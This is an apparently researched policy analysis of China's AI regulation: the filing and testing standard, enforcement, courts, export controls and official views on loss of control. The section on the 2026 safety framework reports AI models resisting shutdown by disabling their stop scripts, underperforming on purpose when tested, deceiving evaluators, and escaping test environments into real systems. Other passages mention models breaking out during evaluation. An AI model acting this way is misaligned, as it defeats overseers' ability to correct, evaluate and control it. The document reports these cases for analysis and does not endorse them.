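**Test questions.** Lantern writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, and updates it every month. The questions must cover all 31 risks in the standard's list. The standard classes eight of these as violations of core socialist values, including inciting subversion, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including those to privacy and health. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly for services in fields like medicine and finance.

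Each risk under the first two headings needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and Lantern can distribute the rest as it likes. Lantern passes a 1,000-question test with up to 100 bad answers.

The last row of the table is meant to stop Lantern from having its chatbot decline anything delicate. The questions that a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as on gender and health, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 15 out of 300.

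**The regulator's review.** Lantern applies through its local cyberspace office, and the filing is complete once it clears the national CAC. According to the Mondaq guide, the application should explain where the model and its training data came from, what the service can do, and how the company controls content and other risks. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials can also require Lantern to explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithms, and to give them technical help with an inspection.

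Foreign companies go through the same procedure. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed a filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the application date, Apple waited more than a year, though one case is weak evidence of the usual wait.

After launch, Lantern must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. It must also label what the chatbot generates, handle complaints, and employ enough people to monitor the service. Users must be able to stop Lantern from training on their conversations in no more than about four clicks. If the chatbot produces something illegal, Lantern must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must repeat its safety assessment after an important update.

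Since 2025, a company has also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. A TC260 guide from the same year sorts AI incidents into four grades. According to AI Safety in China, the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and leaves out loss of control.

If Lantern later adds a character that flirts with users, the human-like chatbot measures also apply, and Lantern needs another assessment before it switches the feature on.

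**Penalties.** The Interim Measures set no fines. Under Article 21, officials apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and then suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The measures on human-like chatbots set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan for violations that endanger someone's life or health and cause harm. For a large company, suspension is much worse than these fines. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

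### How much enforcement is there?

The number of filings has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By the end of April 2026, the totals were 868 and 530, an average of about 30 filings and 24 registrations a month over those four months. From May to October, the averages rose to about 63 filings and 71 registrations a month.

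Part of the rise may be due to a campaign the CAC began in April, which made unfiled and unregistered services an early target. There were also more AI products to register. In the campaign's first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of content and dealt with 26,000 accounts. The 14,000 figure is several times the number of products on the CAC's lists, but it covers many kinds of violations, so it doesn't show how many companies had skipped the filing.

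Local offices do much of the enforcement. By June 2025, platforms had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline under the guidance of Shanghai's office. That month the office also summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app with chatbot characters, over vulgar content. Mondaq's review of 2025 found that local penalties were mostly for content or missing filings.

A completed filing is weak evidence of how a company handles its data. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of police inspections of models and services that had already been filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* (2026). One leading developer had left the training and vetting of its outsourced data labellers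 entirely to suppliers. More than 200 services had not carried out the cybersecurity grading that Chinese law requires.

Lantern had to document its data sourcing and labelling before launch. Either the inspected companies' practices had slipped since filing, or the paperwork had never matched them. The ministry found several companies whose written policies differed from what they did. It did not publish the number inspected or say how serious the problems were, so the 60% could include many minor lapses. But according to *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the ministry itself warned that filing was a condition of entry, not a certificate of safety. It also complained that most operators focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" while neglecting control over data and outputs.

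Outsiders will find it hard to check any of this. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) finds that the standards body has become less transparent. In April 2025, TC260's parent agency issued the standard that Lantern follows, but the text did not go online until the end of June.

### What the rules leave out

Almost all of the filing requirements apply only to companies that offer a service to the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Lantern could therefore train a far more capable model and let its own engineers use it for years without filing anything. The Interim Measures would not yet cover a Chinese company whose models broke out during evaluation, as OpenAI's did, although laws against hacking would still apply.

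The rules also leave a gap around releasing a model's weights. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that publishing weights for others to download may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. In the journal Science in 2025, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including one from DeepSeek, went further and described the exemption of research and open-sourcing as a feature that helps innovation, while suggesting more caution with frontier models. Anyone who later runs the downloaded model as a public service in China has to file it, but someone who runs it at home or outside China does not.

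Some rules also apply to research. The ethics measures of April 2026 require universities, institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The 2025 draft's list of such projects included highly autonomous decision systems and systems that steer public opinion, and AI Safety in China describes the final measures as largely in line with the draft. How much the measures will constrain a frontier laboratory depends on standards that CAICT and another institute have yet to write.

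No binding rule requires a company to test whether its model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and none of the 31 risks in the national standard explicitly mentions such weapons. Questions about nerve gas might come under the promotion of terrorism or the catch-all for other illegal content, and a careful company could choose to include some in its question bank. But the chatbot could answer all of them in full and still reach the 90% pass mark, because all bad answers count equally, regardless of how much damage each could do.

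No binding rule in China gives outside evaluators the continuing access to models during training that Amodei proposes for American laboratories. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, which is more than American regulators can generally do, but Zhao points out that this power applies to a company as a provider of services to the public. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is not binding.

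### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not finalised the additions when the law firm Akin published *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) on 20 November.

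One part is already binding. Until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this requirement unprecedented for a draft catalogue and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests:

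- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.
- It ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The first threshold had no practical effect in October, because the largest known Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is so loose that it could cover almost any well-known model, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify which one to use.

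The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and agents for military or core government use. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the ban would also cover AI with high success rates at writing malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. A company would have to measure those abilities to know whether the ban applied. That brings the draft closer to a dangerous-capability test than anything in the filing procedure, but it would not apply to systems sold only within China.

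As written, the draft export controls leave room for Chinese open-weight models, though a Western reader might take them for the end of such models. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports from the ministry's explanation that foreign customers who reach a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would also be unaffected. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The effect on open-weight models depends largely on whether the licences prove automatic in practice, and on whether the ministry treats the first release of a new model's weights as an export or as publication.

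The ministry's reasons for the draft controls include keeping AI "under human control" and preventing attacks on infrastructure. The controls would also protect Chinese intellectual property and make it harder for foreigners to buy Chinese AI companies. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, but Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. The draft would require an export licence for a similar sale.

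### What may come next

Regulators are preparing additional narrow rules. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes draft CAC measures on "digital virtual humans", which would extend the approach of the chatbot rules to animated characters and presenters. TC260 published a guide to using AI agents securely in July 2026 and released another, on developing them, for comment in September. Neither guide is mandatory. A draft cybercrime law is also pending, but it creates no new obligations for Lantern until the legislature passes it.

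Opinion in China remains divided on a general AI law. Legal scholars have produced three complete drafts, but two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a unified law, one arguing that conditions were "not ripe". For open-weight models, the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance their risks against their benefits. That could close part of the gap for models that a company publishes without running a service, if the tiers come with enforceable duties.

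## Are China's rules only censorship, and have they held back its AI?

Counting what the rules cover is one way to test whether China regulates AI only to censor it. TC260's standard for generative AI, which companies use to assess themselves before a filing, lists 31 risks and sets minimum amounts of testing. The table totals those minimums, using CSET's English translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The keywords are for filters that screen training data and user input.

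| Heading in the standard | Risks | Test questions, at least | Keywords, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | No minimum |
| Inaccuracy and unreliability | 2 | 40 | No minimum |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |

Eight of the risks, about a quarter, come under core socialist values, but not all of them are political. The heading also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, which many democracies restrict too. Three are explicitly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or the national image, and undermining national unity. That count is probably too low, because officials can interpret most of the others broadly. "False and harmful information"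 can include any rumour the authorities dislike, and the last item covers whatever else the law prohibits. Counting everything except violence and pornography as political gives seven.

Politics gets more testing than its share of the listed risks suggests. Core socialist values make up 26% of the risks, but 35% of the questions and 64% of the keywords that the standard reserves for particular risks. Companies choose the remaining questions and keywords, which make up 870 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted bank and 7,500 of the 10,000 keywords in the smallest permitted library. Depending on what companies add, questions on socialist values could make up between 20% and 64% of that bank. The questions that a chatbot must refuse need to cover only the first two headings, so a company can pass the refusal test without any questions about privacy or copyright.

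### What counts as a violation

A list of headings doesn't show what a censor would put under each one. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies had helped write, and that were put on sale as a supplement to the standard. According to these samples, advocating human rights can threaten state power, a public artwork can be a form of extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China can endanger national security. The samples suggest that seven is a more accurate count than three.

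Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and replied with statements about the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture. Alibaba's named some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that there was any such process.

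Colville concludes that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". By the state's standards, a chatbot must withhold some true information to count as "safe". Colville adds that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include AI helping authoritarian governments shape public opinion.

A test of three models on a few questions can't show how often this happens. But Colville used DeepSeek's model through an outside host, so the evasion probably came from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's site. If so, foreigners who run the model would get the same answer.

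Samm Sacks, writing in November 2026 without mentioning Colville, accepts much of this. She says the government's review of a model mainly checks whether it complies with censorship. But she also thinks the rules offer real protection. She argues that the Party has to look responsive to keep its authority, so it often regulates after something goes wrong at home. For example, when Baidu deployed a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention.

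Sacks and Colville disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If Sacks is right, the Party does protect workers and teenagers, even if its reasons are selfish. Colville accepts that the standard includes safety for citizens and users, but argues that political security comes first.

### Protections for minors and consumers

The measures on human-like chatbots have the least to do with censorship. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as moving "well beyond" the early focus on content controls. The final measures ban virtual partners for minors, and Article 8 forbids "excessively catering to users" of any age in ways that induce dependence or damage their real relationships. According to Just Security, an American law and policy website, Article 8 also prohibits emotionally manipulating users into decisions against their own interests. The Straits Times' *ByteDance,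 Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that providers may not train future models on sensitive conversations.

Older rules often protect and control people in the same article, so they cannot be counted cleanly as either protection or control. Asia Society's 2023 paper *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* discusses the provisions on recommendation algorithms, which forbid companies to push content that might harm minors, for example by leading them into conduct "contrary to social mores". The same provisions require platforms to "transmit positive energy", which the paper calls one of Xi's favourite euphemisms for censorship. The deepfake provisions require consent from people whose faces users alter, and also require companies to dispel rumours.

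The paper also points out the Chinese government's hypocrisy in banning companies from using algorithms to run fake accounts while flooding platforms with bots to bury news it dislikes. The protections mostly restrain companies and other users rather than the state.

### The courts in 2026

Several Chinese courts ruled in 2026 on jobs lost to AI. One worker, Zhou, supervised quality at a technology company in Hangzhou, where his duties included filtering out content that was illegal or violated privacy. When the company began using language models for the job, it offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused, and the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan.

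The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court found the dismissal unlawful, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", typically something like a merger or a relocation. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI didn't qualify, and that offering other work at a 40% pay cut wasn't reasonable.

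A Guangzhou court ruled similarly in the case of Wei, a graphic designer, and ordered the company to pay 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of 41,000 in severance. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes the judge as saying employers "cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees".

Neither court forbade companies to replace people with software, but the rulings make doing so more expensive, though not by much in Wei's case. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its labour laws rigorously. Government policy still mostly encourages companies to hold off on layoffs, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026). Still, these cases have nothing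 to do with controlling speech.

Courts have been lenient about liability for ordinary chatbot mistakes. One user relied on a chatbot's description of a university campus that did not exist. The chatbot's output included an assurance that the description was right, a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and an invitation to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026. The court classed the output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

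In a defamation case, however, Baidu had to apologise after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG describes the courts' approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". This approach partly supports the censorship view, since a company risks less by giving a false answer than by producing forbidden content.

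In another case, a court made two companies pay 100,000 yuan over an AI tool that wrote fake product recommendation posts, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case puts spotlight on fake online* (2026). Shoppers stand to benefit, but the money went to the social media platform, which had sued for unfair competition.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to judges on AI disputes, known as the Opinions. Sacks calls it a ruling, but it decides no case and, as Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) points out, creates no new rights or forms of liability. It tells courts how to apply existing law:

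- People can sue if someone uses AI to copy their face or voice without consent. Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* adds that they can ask for an injunction when waiting would cause serious harm.
- Businesses may be liable if their algorithms offer customers unreasonably different terms for the same goods. Shoppers can seek punitive damages over fraudulent AI celebrity endorsements, according to Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*.
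- Producers and sellers are liable for defective AI products, but only physical ones, such as robots and cars.

The last point matters because product liability doesn't depend on proving fault, so someone hurt by a defective robot has an easier case than someone hurt by a chatbot's advice. Sacks obscures this difference by saying in summary that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harms from self-driving to price discrimination.

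China regulates AI for more than censorship. Its rules also cover job losses, cloned voices and emotional dependence, concerns that censorship doesn't explain. But political control is the first purpose of the review that a public chatbot must pass before launch. Western governments could reasonably adopt China's limits on emotional manipulation and still refuse to recognise that review as a safety test.

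### Four years of rules and a smaller gap

If regulation makes a country lose the AI race, and China's rules are demanding and go beyond censorship, then China should have fallen behind. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the opposite happened. He wrote in June, a day after Trump signed an order for voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release.

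According to Sheehan, China had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world for four years. When its generative AI measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind America's and seemed likely to fall further behind. Instead, Chinese companies largely caught up, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's success cut the value of American technology stocks by hundreds of billions of dollars.

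Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between US and Chinese AI in spring 2026 at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. David Sacks's estimate that June was longer, at six to nine months, but still well below the earlier one.

Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation caused any of this. He thinks policy matters much less than capital, research talent and computing power. In his view, China did well because it trains more top AI researchers than any other country and has large companies with strong engineering. He also credits the way Beijing regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible" (*xiao, kuai, ling*). Regulators issue narrow rules quickly, leave details to technical standards, and learn from frequent meetings with companies. He concludes only that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

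### What the rules cost

The rules did burden some Chinese companies. Sheehan says some waited several months for approval, while others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI into industrial applications.

The main manual checks in the standard are probably a small part of the burden. For a chatbot that handles only text, they cover about 5,600 items: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers, and 600 questions that test what the chatbot refuses. One person spending a minute on each could finish in about two and a half weeks. Filtering all the training data, documenting where it came from and waiting for the regulator must be a far greater burden. A wait of several months is as long as Asia Society's estimate of the gap between the two countries in AI.

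The measures on human-like chatbots had more visible effects. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed features that let users design their own chatbot characters, and NetEase closed a companion app, according to *Why AI 'girlfriends', virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* in The Indian Express. Users had made tutors and personal assistants with these features as well as romantic partners, so some harmless uses were lost too. Sacks heard similar worries from technology companies when she visited China that summer, and reports that some pulled their AI agents from app stores to be safe. ByteDance could direct its users to a separate companion app, but a small developer may not have another product to offer.

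Beijing has also softened rules that would have placed a heavier burden on developers. In 2023 it dropped the demand for "true and accurate" output, and it later narrowed its measures on human-like chatbots, whose draft might have covered virtually every chatbot. Developers including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the generative AI standard used to test their own models.

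The courts have also made allowances for industry. In the imaginary campus case, the judges warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. The Supreme People's Court's guidance generally lets developers train on personal information that is already public, unless the person objects or the effect on them is significant, as Hunton's *China’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes* explains. In the Chinese text of the guidance, the court also asks judges to help create an environment that tolerates failure.

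China's record is therefore better evidence about the effects of rules that officials keep adjusting, often in industry's favour, than about the effects of a rigid law.

### Would China have caught up faster without them?

A shrinking gap doesn't prove that the rules were harmless. The United States was tightening its chip controls over the same years, and Asia Society uses the same trend to argue that denying China computing power won't preserve an American lead. If the shrinking gap showed that Chinese regulation did no damage, it would also show that American chip controls did none.

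Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in The Wire China, argues that the chip controls have failed. Jordan Schneider, interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the race is really about computing power. It seems more likely that China's rules and the chip controls both slowed it somewhat, but that other factors outweighed them. Sheehan suggests talent and engineering. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's published research and, as Amodei complains, from its models' outputs.

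Sheehan thinks American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, as Anthropic's Mythos model showed. He attributes this to their greater capital and computing power, which fits his view that these matter more than rules. But it also means that "caught up" describes where Chinese companies stood at one point in time.

China's progress in AI may also influence how strictly it regulates the technology. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, an earlier Carnegie paper that Sheehan's article cites, found that the balance between control and growth shifts with Beijing's view of how its technology compares with other countries'. If officials loosen rules when they feel behind and tighten them when they feel confident, strict rules will tend to coincide with strong companies even if the rules harm those companies.

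The gap between the best models is also a poor measure of that harm. Companies that abandoned generative AI in 2023 don't appear in model rankings. And because the rules mostly apply to public services, a laboratory can train its next model while it waits for permission to launch the last one. Better evidence would be the number of start-ups that gave up, or the time between finishing a model and releasing it to the Chinese public, but Sheehan gives no figures for either.

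China gained ground on America despite regulating AI more heavily, so regulation does not always hand the lead to a rival. No one knows how much faster China might have moved without its rules. Sheehan's argument is a good answer to the claim that a voluntary 30-day test would make America lose the race, because Chinese companies face much heavier requirements. It is less useful for judging proposals to slow or supervise the training of the most capable models, because China's binding rules barely cover that training.

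## How seriously does the Chinese state take catastrophic risk?

China's binding rules barely cover the training of the most capable models, so the state's views on catastrophic risk have to be read from its guidance, speeches and essays. These have changed quickly. In September 2024 a standards committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI competing with humans for control. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival, though neither text requires companies to act on the risk.

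### Three versions of the framework

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since. The 2024 version divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people use it. The 2025 version added a third class, "derivative" risks, which affect society at large, and the 2026 version keeps all three.

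The table shows how the three versions of the framework cover five dangers. The first two columns draw on Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. The last column draws mainly on the text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

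| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious actors could get at knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Extremists and terrorists could learn about these weapons through a model's ability to retrieve documents | Attackers can direct complex cyberattacks in ordinary language and build autonomous cyberweapons |
| Open-weight models | No real discussion | Flaws spread to models built on a faulty one; criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove the safety mechanisms, and nobody can patch every copy |
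| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Models have already resisted shutdown and broken out of tests |
| Recursive self-improvement | Absent from that scenario | Not named in that scenario, though the "leap" comes close | A "self-accelerating" trend is already visible |
| Deception of evaluators | Absent from that scenario | Absent from that scenario | Models may deceive evaluators and hide what they can do |
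| Asked of developers | General advice | Keep weapons data out of training; build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Build safety into every stage from design to retirement; have a person approve an agent's high-risk actions |

In the first two versions, TC260 wrote about what a future AI might do. In the third, it cites industry reports of what models have already done. Some refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them. Others noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. This last case sounds very much like the OpenAI incident of July 2026, although TC260 names no company. TC260 adds that such behaviour raises doubts about whether safety tests work.

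The preface to the 2026 version also warns that recursive self-improvement may come to develop faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for vigilance. Amodei had published much the same worry two days earlier, but TC260 is unlikely to have taken it from him, because a bilingual document of some 130 pages takes longer than two days to write. TC260 wants experts to "actively research" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks, whereas Amodei wanted companies to slow down.

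The framework's recommendations to developers have become more detailed but are still not binding. The 2025 version has more than 30 measures, arranged by stage of development and use, including a way to roll a model back to an earlier version. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website, describes the testing that officials now have in mind, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews likens the measures for agents in a 2026 appendix to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and loses its credentials when it is retired.

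The advice on open-weight models was the weakest part of the 2025 version. Sheehan and Singer call it "unsatisfying", since it amounted to saying that someone should assess more carefully how flaws spread. According to a September 2026 interview on the state television programme News 1+1, the 2026 version goes further and lists things that people who download an open model may not do with it. That helps only if they comply, and because the guidance is voluntary, someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards is unlikely to do so.

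In the same interview, Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. This gives developers some reason to follow it, especially those that need the CAC's goodwill for their next filing.

Chinese officials use the phrase "loss of control" for several different things. In the 2025 framework, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons means that the wrong people learn how to make them. In the 2026 version, the same Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), also covers a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse. Only some uses refer to an AI that escapes human authority, so a high count of the word is weak evidence of concern about that risk.

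The framework's opening principles also call promoting AI innovation the "first task" and preventing risks the starting point and goal of governance. They promise regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products with some room for mistakes. The framework lists other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, alongside hallucinations and poisoned data, because these controls could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Few Western safety researchers would call this a safety risk, but the term *anquan* covers it.

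### Why CAICT ranked loss of control so low

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results. Severe and likely risks that already exist come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority. Self-awareness and loss of control, which CAICT associates with AGI, get "medium-low" priority because, although they would be extremely severe, they are unlikely in the near term and depend on immature technology.

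The method accounts for much of this result, so the ranking doesn't prove that China isn't worried. Two of the three criteria count against future risks, so a catastrophe caused by a machine that nobody has built yet could hardly rank first, however many people it might kill. CAICT also made its ranking eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. The same criteria would probably put loss of control higher today, because the risk is now harder to call remote. CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

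The ranking is not binding, but it is some evidence of what officials think, as well as think-tank staff. According to ChinAI, the report's four authors include people from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

CAICT focused its own testing on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated 11 of them medium or high risk. Non-experts got working attack code out of the models in about a third of their attempts. Concordia AI was surprised that CAICT's report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks.

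Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control, which carries much more authority. It described the risks involving both AI and dual-use chemicals (those with civilian and military uses) as "increasingly prominent". This was apparently the first central government policy document to say so. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters had no such warning about AI. Concordia AI suspects that the white paper singled out chemicals because China had just co-hosted a workshop on them with the international chemical weapons watchdog. If so, the warning was included at least partly for diplomatic reasons.

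### What officials said in 2026

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to CNA. Users are to keep the final say over decisions. The NDRC and the industry ministry spend most of their time promoting AI, so their signatures show that concern about these risks extends beyond the CAC. Reuters's report on the policy doesn't mention any penalty for developers who fall short.

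At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping told officials to pay close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a different edition of the Reuters report. Nobody in China has more authority than Xi, but he was less specific than anyone below him. Safety was the second of his four points, after openness and innovation. Premier Li Qiang had already said at the previous year's conference that humans should always control AI.

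However, the 2026 framework and the November essay in the Party journal contain an identical clause calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The part about human control matches Reuters' quotation from Xi's speech, which is probably the source for both. The calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response date back to the Politburo session of April 2025. This is good evidence that the leadership has settled on a position and that the bureaucracy is repeating it. It also means that a foreign analyst who finds the sentence in three places has found only one independent statement.

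Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September. The second was that leaps in capability were overturning established approaches to security and creating "extreme loss-of-control risks", according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. A bureau deputy ranks far below Xi, but the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, and Wang described a specific failure rather than a general principle.

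**Chen Yixin.** The state security minister's essay appeared twelve days later in the CAC's own magazine. The financial website JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) set out Chen's six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to attack China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, which endangers critical infrastructure.
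3. Foreign spies collect more secrets, and careless Chinese users leak data to foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries monopolise the technology and restrict others' access to it.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions disrupt social order, and laws can't keep up.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

Loss of control is not on the list. The second item comes closest, since Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the danger he describes is what people could do with them. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction, and says Chen's top concern is social stability. The Chinese wording is narrower and refers to political security, the security of the system, and ideological security. Chen's proposed remedies begin with the Party's overall leadership.

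Within two weeks of each other, a CAC official listed extreme loss of control second among five risks, and a more senior official from a spy agency left it off a list of six. The simplest explanation is that a spy agency focuses on threats from enemies. Still, the difference makes it harder to speak of "Beijing's view" as if every ministry held the same one.

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered the American warnings by complaining about fearmongering. A day later he said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two remarks are compatible because Guo objected more to who was giving the warnings, and what they wanted from China, than to the idea that AI could escape control.

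On 16 November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. He or she adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article that covered only the challenges.

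jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also warns that some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Even on the looser reading, the part about human survival is clear enough.

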